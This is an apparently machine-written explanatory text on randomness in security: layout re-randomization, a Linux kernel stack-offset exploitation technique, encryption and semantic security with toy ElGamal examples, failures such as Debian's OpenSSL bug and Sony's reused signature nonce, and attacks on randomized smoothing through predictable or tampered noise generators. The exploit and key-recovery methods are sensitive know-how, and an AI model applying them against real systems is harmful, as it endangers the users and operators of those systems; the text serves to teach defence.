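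Redrawing the layout adds at most one bit of security against guessing, even if the attacker first fills memory with copies of the attack code so that many different guesses would work. To stop an attack that follows a single leak, the defender has to redraw the layout between the leak and the attack. Evans and colleagues thought redrawing that often would take too many resources for most services. They thought redrawing was most promising against attacks that collect a secret piece by piece, because each redraw makes the attacker start over.

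They modelled this for a defence that scrambles a program's instructions with a four-byte key, so that code an attacker injects turns into nonsense. As with a canary, the attacker can test one byte at a time. If the defender redraws the key every m probes, the attacker has to find all four bytes within m probes. For m up to 256, the chance of this is m(m−1)(m−2)(m−3)/24 divided by 256^4. The average number of probes before the attack succeeds is then roughly as follows:

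| Key redrawn | Average number of probes |
|---|---|
| Never | 514 |
| Every 100 probes | 110,000 |
| Every 50 probes | 930,000 |
| Every 25 probes | 8.5 million |
| Every 4 probes | 17 billion |

In the last case, the attacker would do better to guess all four bytes together, which takes 4.3 billion tries on average, only twice the 2.1 billion needed to guess a fixed key all at once. Redrawing can therefore restore the security lost to the byte-by-byte leak, but it can add at most one bit beyond that.

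Evans and colleagues considered redrawing every 50 or 100 probes ineffective, because the attacker's chance of success soon passes 90%. That seems a little harsh, given how much redrawing can slow an attack. Shacham and colleagues' attack made about 150 guesses a second. At that speed, redrawing every 100 probes would lengthen the attack from a few seconds to 12 minutes, and redrawing every 25 would lengthen it to more than 15 hours. Evans and colleagues also reported that redrawing such keys every 100 milliseconds slowed programs by 14% on average. An attacker making 150 guesses a second could make only about 15 in that time, though a faster attacker could make more.

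A defender can avoid secrets altogether by running two copies of a server and sending every input to both. All addresses start with 0 in one copy and with 1 in the other. An attack that depends on an absolute address can therefore work in at most one copy, and a monitor treats any difference between the copies' behaviour as a sign of attack. This defence works even if the attacker knows both layouts in full. However, the server must handle every request twice, and the copies must otherwise behave identically, which is difficult for programs that run several threads at once. Attacks that don't rely on absolute addresses can still succeed.

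### When a new draw helps the attacker

Linux can re-randomize one part of its layout far more often than Shuffler does. A program makes a *system call* when it asks the kernel to do something, such as write to a file, and the kernel keeps its working data for the call on a stack. With stack offset randomization on, the kernel shifts this data by a new random amount at every call. According to the Linux kernel's documentation, this provides "roughly 5 bits of entropy" and makes attacks harder if they need predictable stack addresses or reuse an address from one call in another.

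Horn (2025), in *abusing CONFIG_RANDOMIZE_KSTACK_OFFSET to assist with exploitation*, reported that the feature had helped him attack the kernel. He had found a flaw that malicious code inside Chrome's sandbox could use to take control of the whole machine. As he explained on Google Project Zero's blog, the flaw let him read almost any kernel memory, but he could change it only by adding 1 to a number at an awkward position, 68 bytes past a multiple of 256. He looked for a long time for something useful that the kernel would put there, but found nothing great.

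Horn then tried the stack, which Debian's version of the kernel randomly shifts by up to 1,008 bytes in steps of 16, giving 64 possible positions. He could now target anything 4 bytes past a multiple of 16, rather than exactly 68 bytes past a multiple of 256, because the random shift would sooner or later move it to the right place. He chose a number that limits how much data the kernel copies into a buffer. His program repeated the same system call, reading the kernel's memory each time to see where the stack had landed, and went ahead only when the number was in the right place. Adding 1 to the number's upper half raised the limit by 4 gigabytes, so the kernel wrote his data past the end of the buffer.

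If one of the 64 positions is right, this takes 64 calls on average. Horn's exploit needed two such alignments, one for some fake data and one for the number, so about 128 calls would be enough. This target might never have been in the right place if the stack never shifted.

A guesser has to act before finding out whether the guess was right, and a wrong guess usually crashes something. Horn could look at each draw before acting and skip the bad ones without risking a crash. A public-distribution guarantee would not apply to his attack either, since it requires the attacker to choose the attack before the value is drawn. Redrawing limits how long a leak stays useful, but an attacker who can wait for a good draw may prefer a system that redraws often, because each redraw is another chance to get one.

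Horn suggested that the kernel could instead pick one offset for each type of system call when the machine starts. If a machine's offsets didn't suit the attack, the attacker would then have to wait for a restart or try another machine. If each of the two alignments required one particular position out of 64, only about one machine in 4,096 would have both.

This remedy has two drawbacks. Calls of the same type would always get the same offset, which helps an attacker who needs to line up data from two calls. This is a concern because one type, ioctl, covers many different operations. The offset would also become a lasting secret, so the protection could be weaker against attackers who only need to know its value.

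Removing the attacker's ability to read memory may not solve the problem either. Horn points to an attack called Blindside, which triggers a memory flaw while the processor is working ahead on instructions it may later discard. The attacker can use this to learn what they need, then exploit the same flaw during normal execution.

Linux still redraws the offset at every call. In March 2026, Cook, in *[PATCH v5 0/2] Fix bugs and performance of kstack offset randomisation*, accepted a fix for a different weakness. The kernel stored a separate offset for each processor, and Roberts, in *[PATCH v5 1/2] randomize_kstack*, explained that an attacker could force a program to switch processors in the middle of a call. The old processor's offset then stayed the same, so it was predictable for the next call there. The fix stores the offset with the running task instead. A kernel change by Gleixner (2026)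 in July kept the randomization in place on x86 processors. The offset is now harder to predict, but Horn did not need to predict it, because he could read where the stack had landed before deciding whether to attack.

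## Encryption: a secret key and fresh randomness for each message

Secure public-key encryption uses a new random value for every message, just as Linux uses a new stack offset for every system call. The random value makes two encryptions of the same message differ, so nobody can identify a message by encrypting guesses and comparing the results with the ciphertext.

In *public-key encryption*, the receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and keeps a second key secret, which decrypts. Suppose a board member votes on a merger by sending the company secretary an encrypted "yes" or "no", and the encryption uses no randomness. An eavesdropper can look up the secretary's public key, encrypt both words, and see which result matches the intercepted message. This reveals the vote without breaking the cipher, and a longer key would not prevent it.

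Hash functions have the same problem, as an incident in late 2026 showed. The cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson knew the title of an unreleased Anthropic paper and posted a hash of it so that he could later prove he had known. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), Michael DeBono then used the language models Gemini and Fable to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash. If Hoskinson had hashed the title with a long random salt and kept the salt secret until the paper came out, DeBono could not have checked his guesses.

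### What an eavesdropper may learn

Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, described two weaknesses in the public-key ciphers of the time. A function that is hard to reverse in general may be easy to reverse when the input is an English sentence, or may reveal part of the input. They compared these ciphers to a handkerchief over the face, which hides a person's identity from strangers but not from close friends, and leaves height and hair colour visible to everyone. They wanted people to be able to play poker over the telephone, where revealing just a card's suit would spoil the game. Another researcher had already found that an earlier scheme for telephone poker leaked one bit about each card.

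*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) defined a much stronger goal, *semantic security*. An eavesdropper who sees a message's encrypted form, or *ciphertext*, must not be able to efficiently compute anything about the message that they couldn't compute without the ciphertext. The eavesdropper knows the encryption algorithm, including how it draws its random values, and knows how likely each message is.

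They define semantic security using three games. In the first, the attacker must guess some fact about a randomly chosen message without seeing its ciphertext. In the second, the attacker sees the ciphertext. In the third, the attacker can also choose which fact to guess after studying the encryption algorithm. A system is semantically secure if no efficient attacker wins the third game noticeably more often than the first. For example, if 70% of board members vote yes, anyone can guess a vote correctly 70% of the time by always guessing "yes". Seeing the encrypted vote must not raise that figure noticeably.

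Their own scheme encrypts one bit at a time. Suppose the public key is the pair of numbers 21 and 5. To encrypt a 0, the sender picks a random number with no factor in common with 21, squares it, and takes the remainder after dividing by 21. To encrypt a 1, the sender also multiplies the square by 5 before taking the remainder. A 0 always becomes 1, 4 or 16, and a 1 always becomes 5, 17 or 20. The receiver knows that 21 is 3 × 7, and divides the ciphertext by 3. A remainder of 1 means the bit was 0, and a remainder of 2 means it was 1.

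21 is easy to factor, so real keys use the product of two very large primes. Goldwasser and Micali assumed that nobody can efficiently tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1 without knowing the primes. The scheme is wasteful because, with a 2,048-bit public number, it turns every bit of the message into 2,048 bits. The word "yes" takes up about 6 kilobytes.

### The indistinguishability game

Cryptographers usually test for semantic security with a simpler game, which the textbook chapter *Public key encryption* sets out between an attacker and a challenger:

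1. The challenger generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length, m₀ and m₁.
3. The challenger picks b = 0 or b = 1 at random, encrypts m_b with fresh randomness, and sends the attacker the ciphertext.
4. The attacker guesses b.

The messages need to be equally long because encryption usually doesn't hide length, so a real system would have to pad "no" to the length of "yes". Blind guessing is right half the time, so the attacker's *advantage* measures how far they depart from that:

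Adv = 2 × |Pr[the attacker guesses b correctly] − 1/2|.

An attacker who is right 51% of the time has an advantage of 0.02. If encryption uses no randomness, the attacker can encrypt m₀ and compare the result with the ciphertext it was given, so it is always right and has an advantage of 1. A scheme passes if every efficient attacker's advantage is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the key length.

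Security in this game is equivalent to semantic security. If an attacker could learn some fact from ciphertexts, the attacker's answers would differ noticeably for some two messages, and an attacker who found and submitted those two would win the game. Goldwasser and Micali proved that security in the game implies semantic security, and later work proved the converse.

The game involves only one ciphertext, but a public key may be used to encrypt millions of messages. *Public key encryption* proves that an attacker who sees Q ciphertexts has at most Q times the advantage available against one. If the advantage against one ciphertext is 2^−80, the advantage against 2^20 ciphertexts (about a million) is at most 2^−60.

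This is a public-distribution guarantee in one respect. The attacker chooses the messages knowing exactly how the challenger draws keys and random values, so publishing the distribution doesn't weaken the guarantee. But the drawn values must stay hidden even after the attacker has chosen the messages. An attacker who learned the random value used to produce a ciphertext could encrypt m₀ with the same value and compare the result with the ciphertext, just as if the encryption had used no randomness.

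### ElGamal with small numbers

Taher Elgamal's 1985 encryption scheme is simple enough to work through by hand. All calculations use remainders after division by a prime, here 23. The public number g is 2 and the receiver's secret key is 6. The receiver computes 2^6 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18, and publishes 18 as the public key.

To encrypt the message 4, the sender draws a random number r, which cryptographers often call a *coin*, and sends 2^r and 4 × 18^r. The receiver raises the first part to the power 6 and divides the second part by the result. This works because (2^r)^6 equals (2^6)^r, which is 18^r.

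| Step | r = 3 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First part: 2^r | 8 | 9 |
| Mask: 18^r | 13 | 3 |
| Second part: 4 × mask | 6 | 12 |
| Receiver recomputes the mask: (first part)^6 | 13 | 3 |
| Receiver divides the second part by the mask | 4 | 4 |

Division also works with remainders. Since 13 × 16 = 208 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23, dividing by 13 is the same as multiplying by 16. Dividing 6 by 13 therefore gives 6 × 16 = 96, which leaves a remainder of 4. The ciphertexts (8, 6) and (9, 12) have nothing obvious in common, but both decrypt to 4.

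If the key 6 leaks, the attacker can decrypt every message that anyone has sent or will send to this receiver. If the coin 3 leaks, the attacker can compute 18^3 = 13 and divide 6 by it, which reveals the first message. This doesn't help with the second message, because the sender drew a different coin for it. It also doesn't help the attacker find the key, because they could already make as many such examples as they liked by picking coins and encrypting messages with the public key.

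The sender also has to use a different coin for each message. If the sender uses r = 3 again to encrypt the message 9, the result is (8, 2), and an eavesdropper can see from the repeated 8 that the coin is the same. Dividing 6 by 2 shows that the first message is three times the second. Anyone who knows that the second message is 9 can then compute the first as 3 × 9 = 27, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23.

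Choosing messages carelessly can also leak information, even with a good key and good randomness. The powers of 2 produce only eleven of the twenty-two possible remainders, and the mask is always one of them: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 13, 16 or 18. Multiplying the mask by a number on this list gives another number on the list, but multiplying it by 5 never does. An attacker in the indistinguishability game can therefore submit 4 and 5, check whether the second part of the ciphertext is on the list, and always win. An attacker can check this quickly for large primes too, so ElGamal is semantically secure only if the messages all come from the list.

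Semantic security also protects only against eavesdroppers. An attacker who can alter messages can change (8, 6) to (8, 12), which decrypts to 8 instead of 4. If the receiver reveals the result, the attacker can halve it to recover the original message. Stronger definitions cover such attacks by letting the attacker ask for the decryption of any ciphertext except the one they are trying to read.

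### Numbers that may be public

A *nonce* is a number that a system uses only once with a given key. In many ciphers, the sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender computes a long string of random-looking bits from the key and a nonce, then flips each bit of the message where the corresponding bit of the string is 1. The sender can transmit the nonce openly, and can even use 1, 2, 3 and so on as nonces, because nobody can compute the string without the key.

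Using the same nonce twice, however, produces the same string twice. Suppose the string is 0110 and the messages are 1010 and 0011. The ciphertexts are 1100 and 0101. They differ in the first and last bits, and so do the messages. An eavesdropper who knows one message can work out the other, and one who knows neither can often work out both if they are ordinary text.

The word is confusing because digital signatures also use a number that cryptographers call a nonce, and that one has to stay secret. A *digital signature* is a value that only the holder of a secret signing key can compute for a given message, but anyone can check with the matching public key. Websites use signatures to prove their identity, and some systems use them to show where an image came from. In the widely used schemes DSA and its elliptic-curve version, ECDSA, the signer draws a secret random number k for each signature.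 The table compares the four kinds of value:

| Value | May the attacker know it? | May it repeat? | Cost of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElGamal secret key | No | Yes, the receiver keeps it for many messages | Every message sent to that receiver |
| ElGamal coin | No | No | One message |
| Nonce in a shared-key cipher | Yes | No | None |
| Signature nonce k | No | No | The signing key |

In the last row, leaking a fresh value exposes a long-term secret. Drawing a new value for each use therefore limits the damage from a leak only if the leaked value doesn't help the attacker find the key.

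### Three failures

Computers get these values from random number generators, which can fail unnoticed because a ciphertext or key made with poor randomness looks and works like any other. In September 2006, a maintainer of the Linux distribution Debian removed some lines from its version of OpenSSL, the software that many programs use for encryption, because an error-finding tool had flagged them for reading uninitialised memory. One of those lines also supplied the generator with nearly all its real randomness.

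The only randomness left was the process number, which Linux assigns to each running program and which went up to 32,768. For each type and size of key, a given type of machine could produce only about that many keys. A key might be 2,048 bits long but have only 15 bits of entropy, so attackers could generate all the possible keys beforehand and try each one. Debian fixed the generator in May 2008, after about 20 months, but existing keys were still weak, and administrators had to find and replace them. They also had to replace DSA keys made on unaffected machines if those keys had been used to sign anything on an affected one, because an attacker who could guess the signature's random number k could compute the private key.

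Sony made a simpler mistake with the PlayStation 3, which runs only software with a valid Sony signature. In December 2010, a group called fail0verflow showed that Sony had used the same k for every signature, so two signatures were enough to find the signing key.

The numbers from the ElGamal example show how. Since 2^11 leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 23, signers can do the remaining arithmetic with remainders after division by 11. A signer with secret key x = 6 draws k = 3 and computes R = 2^3 = 8. For a message whose hash is h, the signature consists of R and

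s = (h + xR)/k.

A message with hash 5 gets s = 3, and one with hash 1 gets s = 9. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the unknown key and gives k = (5 − 1)/(3 − 9) = 3. The attacker then rearranges the first message's equation to get x = (sk − h)/R = (3 × 3 − 5)/8 = 6. Sony used elliptic curves and much larger numbers, but the algebra is the same. With the key, anyone could sign software that a PlayStation 3 would accept as Sony's.

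The algebra also shows why k must be secret. An attacker who knows k for a single signature can compute the key from the last equation. With enough signatures, a few bits of each k can be sufficient.

The third failure was probably deliberate. In 2006, NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG, a pseudorandom generator with two fixed public constants, P and Q. In simplified form, a generator in state s outputs Q^s and then moves to state P^s. Anyone who knows a number d such that P = Q^d can raise the output to the power d to get the next state, because (Q^s)^d = P^s, and can then predict all later output.

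For example, let Q = 2, P = 18 and d = 6, again with remainders after division by 23. From state 3, the generator outputs 8 and moves to state 13. Someone who knows d computes 8^6 = 13 and predicts the next output, 2^13 = 4. An ElGamal receiver uses the same calculation to recover the mask, so each output in effect encrypts the next state for whoever knows d. The real generator uses points on an elliptic curve and drops 16 bits from each output, but the attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities.

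Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed this out in 2007. They didn't know whether anyone had the secret number, but the standard didn't explain where its constants came from. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strongly suggested that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had planted the weakness, and NIST withdrew the generator the following year.

All three systems used sound encryption or signature schemes. Debian's generator had too few possible seeds, Sony reused a value that had to be fresh each time, and Dual_EC_DRBG had a second secret that its users didn't know about. Poor random number generators can also undermine the random noise that some machine-learning defences rely on.

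### Relying less on the generator

Instead of drawing k at random, signers can compute it from the signing key and the message with a keyed pseudorandom function, as described in RFC 6979, an internet standard from 2013. Different messages then get different values of k, except with negligible probability, and nobody without the key can compute them. The signer still needs good randomness once, to create the key. Signing the same message twice gives the same signature, which is harmless because a signature doesn't have to hide the message.

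However, an attacker with physical access to a device can sometimes make it miscalculate. If the device signs the same message twice and miscalculates one signature, it may use the same k in two different equations, as Sony did. Some newer designs therefore also mix in fresh randomness, so signing is safe if either the random number generator or the calculation works properly.

Public-key encryption needs randomness. If the sender computed the coin from only the message and the public key, anyone could repeat the calculation and recognise an encrypted "yes". *Hedged encryption* computes the coin by hashing the message, the public key and a random value together. This is as secure as ordinary encryption when the random generator is good, and even when it is poor, an attacker has to guess the message and the random value together. A yes-or-no vote with 15 bits of randomness has only 65,536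 combinations, so it isn't safe. A message with 80 bits of entropy would be safe with the same randomness, because nobody can try 2^95 combinations.

Neither method protects old messages if the receiver's secret key leaks. To protect them, the two sides can use a temporary key for each conversation. Suppose they work modulo 23. Alice draws 3 and sends 2^3 = 8, while Bob draws 5 and sends 2^5 = 9. Alice computes 9^3 and Bob computes 8^5, and both get 16. They use this number as the key for one conversation, then delete it along with the 3 and the 5. They use their long-term keys only to sign the exchange, so that an impostor can't take part in it.

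A protocol has *forward secrecy* if an attacker who records a conversation and steals both parties' long-term keys a year later still can't read it. ElGamal lacks forward secrecy because the receiver uses the same secret number for years. TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures websites, uses temporary keys for almost all connections. But a thief with a long-term signing key can still impersonate its owner in new conversations.

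### The unproved assumption

Keeping the drawn values secret isn't enough if someone can compute them from public information. In the toy example, anyone can find the secret key in six steps by listing the powers of 2 until 18 appears: 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18. With a suitable prime of more than 600 digits, no published method for ordinary computers can find the key in a practical time, but nobody has proved that such a method can't exist.

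Goldwasser and Micali openly relied on such an assumption. They noted that complexity theory had not yet proved even a modest lower bound on the difficulty of any natural problem in a famous class of apparently hard problems, while some problems in number theory had resisted centuries of enormous effort. They therefore proved their scheme secure on the condition that one of these number theory problems is hard, by showing that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve the problem.

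*Public key encryption* gives a similar proof for a more practical scheme. The sender draws a random number, encrypts it with a function such as RSA, and hashes it to get a key for encrypting the message itself. If the hash function behaves like a truly random one, then

advantage against the whole scheme ≤ 2 × (chance of reversing RSA) + (advantage against the cipher used for the message).

If someone finds an efficient way to reverse RSA, the inequality will still hold but will no longer guarantee any security. Drawing a new key would not help, because the method would work on that key too.

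Researchers have begun using language models to test these assumptions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports two attacks that researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview, neither of which affected systems in use. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other is a new attack on a shortened version of the standard cipher AES.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported a more serious problem. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed and don't come from a faulty generator or a leaked key. The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. They also said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's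 *post-quantum* standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and rely on different mathematics.

The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, and the companies, which told the US government first, are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government has disclosed whether the findings only weaken the mathematical assumptions or completely break the algorithms. The difference matters in practice because longer keys might be enough if the algorithms are only somewhat weaker than expected.

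*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than expected, while RSA and a larger curve might work as temporary substitutes. Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Nobody has officially confirmed either view.

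The post-quantum standards also rest on unproved assumptions. Just days earlier, Anthropic had published a quantum algorithm that, Reuters reported, lowered the company's "long-term confidence" in two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The algorithm poses no practical threat because it would need a quantum computer with extraordinary resources, and *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that it doesn't break these standards. The joint statement adds that the newly found weaknesses are unrelated to the algorithm. Moving to the new standards therefore still makes sense, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Systems can also combine an old key exchange with ML-KEM, so that an eavesdropper has to break both.

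Deleting temporary keys offers no protection against a mathematical breakthrough. An eavesdropper who recorded Alice's 8 and Bob's 9 can compute the conversation's key by discovering that 8 is 2^3, even if both sides deleted everything years ago. The NSA warned on 2 December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. New standards can't protect the information these adversaries already have.

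## Randomized smoothing: a guarantee against an attacker who knows the noise distribution

Randomized smoothing makes image classifiers harder to fool by adding random noise to images. Its central guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the noise distribution and has unlimited computing power. An encryption key, by contrast, protects messages only while it stays secret and nobody finds a fast way to compute it.

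An image classifier is usually a neural network that turns an image's pixel values into a class, such as "hummingbird". An attacker who knows the network can calculate how each pixel affects the result, then slightly adjust thousands of pixels to make the network give a different class. The image still looks the same to a person. Researchers call the altered image an *adversarial example*.

One defence, *adversarial training*, generates adversarial examples and trains the network to classify them correctly. This makes attacks harder but provides no guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that when one attack on such a network fails, another may still succeed. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. Cohen and colleagues wanted a guarantee that covers every attack up to a certain size.

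The size of a change here is its *ℓ2 norm*, or ordinary length. This is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with those values scaled to run from 0 to 1. A change of length 1 can take one pixel from black to white, which is 255 brightness levels. It can also alter 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

### A vote among noisy copies

The method starts with an ordinary classifier f, the *base classifier*, and builds a *smoothed classifier* g from it. Imagine making endless copies of an image x, adding fresh noise to each copy, and letting f classify them all. The smoothed classifier's answer, g(x), is the class that f gives most often:

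g(x) = the class c with the largest Pr[f(x + noise) = c].

The noise is Gaussian, so each pixel value changes by an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Let pA be the probability that f gives the winning class to a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for x and for every altered image within a distance R of x, where

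R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, 99% of a bell curve lies below the point 2.326 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326. By symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.326.

Suppose σ is 0.5, and f classifies 99% of the noisy copies as a hummingbird and the other 1% as a bee. Then R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) = 1.163, so no change shorter than 1.163 can make g output anything except "hummingbird".

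The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 0.5 × √150,528, or about 194. Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of the noise as drowning out the attacker's small change.

### The worst possible base classifier

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. The noisy copies of x form a cloud of points around x. If an attacker changes the image by v, the whole cloud moves by v. We know only that f labels 99% of the original cloud "hummingbird". We need to find the smallest share of the moved cloud that f could label "hummingbird".

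That share is smallest when f's errors fall at points that are rare in the original cloud but common in the moved one. With Gaussian noise, the ratio between the two densities grows steadily in the direction of v and doesn't change at right angles to it. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to v, which divides the space into two *half-spaces*. It labels everything beyond the boundary "bee" and everything before it "hummingbird". The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, shows that no other arrangement of the errors would be worse.

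Since 1% of the original cloud lies beyond the boundary, the boundary must be 2.326 standard deviations from x. A change of length |v| towards it reduces this distance by |v|/σ standard deviations, so the share of "hummingbird" answers is at least Φ(2.326 − |v|/σ). With σ = 0.5, the figures are:

| Length of the change | Distance to the boundary (standard deviations) | Lowest possible share for "hummingbird" |
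|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.326 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 1.326 | 91% |
| 1.0 | 0.326 | 63% |
| 1.163 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.25 | −0.174 | 43% |

"Hummingbird" wins as long as its share stays above half, which gives the radius of 1.163. With more than two classes, the same argument also limits how much the runner-up's share can grow, and the prediction is guaranteed until the runner-up's highest possible share equals the winner's lowest.

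Equivalently, the score Φ⁻¹(pA) can fall by at most 1/σ for each unit of distance. In the example, it starts at 2.326 and falls by at most 2 per unit, so it can't reach zero before a distance of 1.163.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that pA and pB alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. For any longer change to the input, some base classifier with the same two probabilities makes g give a different answer. A particular network may withstand much larger changes than the formula certifies. They constructed a classifier whose smoothed version gives the same answer everywhere, although the formula certifies only a tiny radius.

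### What the attacker may know

A white-box attacker knows every parameter of f, the noise level σ and the theorem. None of this helps within the radius R, because the theorem covers every change shorter than that, including the best one the attacker could find.

The classifier g has no secret, even though it is built from random noise, because it is a fixed function and noise appears only in its definition. Similarly, the average roll of a fair die is always 3.5, although each roll is random, and an attacker can't change that average by learning that the die is fair. This is a very strong public-distribution guarantee, since an attacker has zero chance of changing g's answer with a small enough change to the input.

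Unlike the security of encryption, the guarantee also doesn't depend on some problem being hard to solve. There is no adversarial example for g within the radius, so a mathematical breakthrough couldn't help an attacker find one.

The proof assumes nothing about f, so in principle smoothing works with any unmodified classifier, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes. In practice, f must classify noisy images well. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network trained only on clean images gives unstable answers under noise, so far fewer of its predictions get a useful radius. Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images. Later systems often put a *denoiser* in front of an ordinary classifier, usually a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to remove noise. The theorem still applies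 because the denoiser and classifier together can be treated as f.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure for certifying an image has four steps:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, typically 100, and take the most common class as a guess at the winner.
2. Classify n new noisy copies, and count how many get that class.
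3. From the count, compute a lower bound on pA that is correct with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The last step counts all remaining votes as the runner-up's, which is always safe and usually close to the truth.

With α = 0.001, 99,000 votes out of 100,000 give a lower bound on pA of about 98.9%. If σ is 0.5, the certified radius is 1.145, slightly less than the 1.163 that an exact pA of 99% would give. But 99 votes out of 100 give a bound of only 91% and a radius of 0.67, because an estimate from so few votes is less certain.

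Even a unanimous vote can't certify an unlimited radius. A class with probability p wins all n votes with probability p^n, so the best lower bound after a unanimous vote is the p for which p^n = α. This puts a ceiling on the radius, shown here for α = 0.001:

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on pA | Largest radius | With σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.5σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 2.5σ | 1.23 |
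| 10,000 | 99.93% | 3.2σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 3.8σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9993% | 4.3σ | 2.17 |

Each tenfold increase in computing adds less than the one before, and sampling is already slow. In 2019, certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, took 110 seconds with 100,000 copies. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet photographs this way at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

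Classifying an image without certifying it is much faster. Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 noisy copies. It answered only if the most common label was far enough ahead, and abstained on 12% of the photographs.

An attacker can exploit the abstentions with a change slightly shorter than R, which may leave "hummingbird" with barely more than half the votes. The exact g still gives the right answer, but a system that samples 100 votes will usually abstain. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead. Here, any change up to length 0.5 leaves at least 91% of the votes for the right class, so a system that samples 100 votes would rarely abstain.

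The estimate also reintroduces a small chance of error. With α = 0.001, the procedure may return too large a radius for up to 50 of the 50,000 photographs on average.

### An attacker who foresees the noise

That error rate assumes the noise is independent of the image. An attacker who can predict the exact noise the system will add can choose the image to suit it, just as someone in the data-processing example could choose the list after seeing the random signs.

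Suppose that, with fresh noise, the system would give a wrong answer for a certain kind of altered image once in 10,000 tries. An attacker who can't predict the noise will almost always fail with any one image. But if they can predict it, they can run the whole procedure on their own computer, try thousands of slightly different images, and submit one that the system will get wrong. They can also guide the search by adjusting the pixels to mislead the particular noisy copies that the system will use. The theorem still holds for g, but the system's sample no longer gives a reliable estimate of g's answer.

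The noise therefore has to be unpredictable until the attacker has committed to an image, but it can be public afterwards. The simplest way to do this is to draw the noise after the image arrives. A system that reuses one seed for every image loses this protection once the seed leaks.

Some machine-learning software seeds its random number generators in ways that don't account for attackers. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) surveys the generators in widely used packages. Keras uses the fixed text "global_seed" as its default seed, PyTorch falls back on the system time on 32-bit Windows, and JAX leaves the choice of seed to the user. NumPy takes its default seeds from a secure source, but the algorithms that generate numbers from them are not cryptographically secure.

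Prabhu and colleagues show the danger of a predictable seed with an example from differential privacy, which adds noise to results to hide individual people's data. One package for training a shared model across many devices seeds this noise from the server's clock. A participant who can place the server's start within a 10-second window has only about 10 million possible seeds (23 bits) to try. The participant can try them offline, then subtract the noise. A smoothed classifier seeded from the clock would have equally predictable noise.

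### An attacker who controls the noise

An attacker may also tamper with the generator. The proof requires Gaussian noise of the stated size centred on the image, and noise of any other shape may sample the surrounding images badly. For example, if all the noise values are positive, the system tests f only on brighter versions of the image and misses any mistakes f makes on darker ones.

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, tested such attacks by modifying PCG64, NumPy's default generator. NumPy turns a random 64-bit number into a Gaussian value by using 8 bits to choose a slice of the bell curve, one bit for the sign, and the other 55 for the position within the slice. One attack changes the sign bit so that the noise is positive more often than negative. Another changes the slice so that values fall closer to zero. This weaker noise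 causes fewer mistakes, so the vote is more one-sided than it would be with the correct noise.

They certified 500 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, using 10,000 noisy copies of each image with σ = 0.25. The crudest attack, which made every noise value positive, inflated one image's certified radius 81-fold. It inflated the radius by more than half for 28% of the images whose predicted class was the same with and without the attack.

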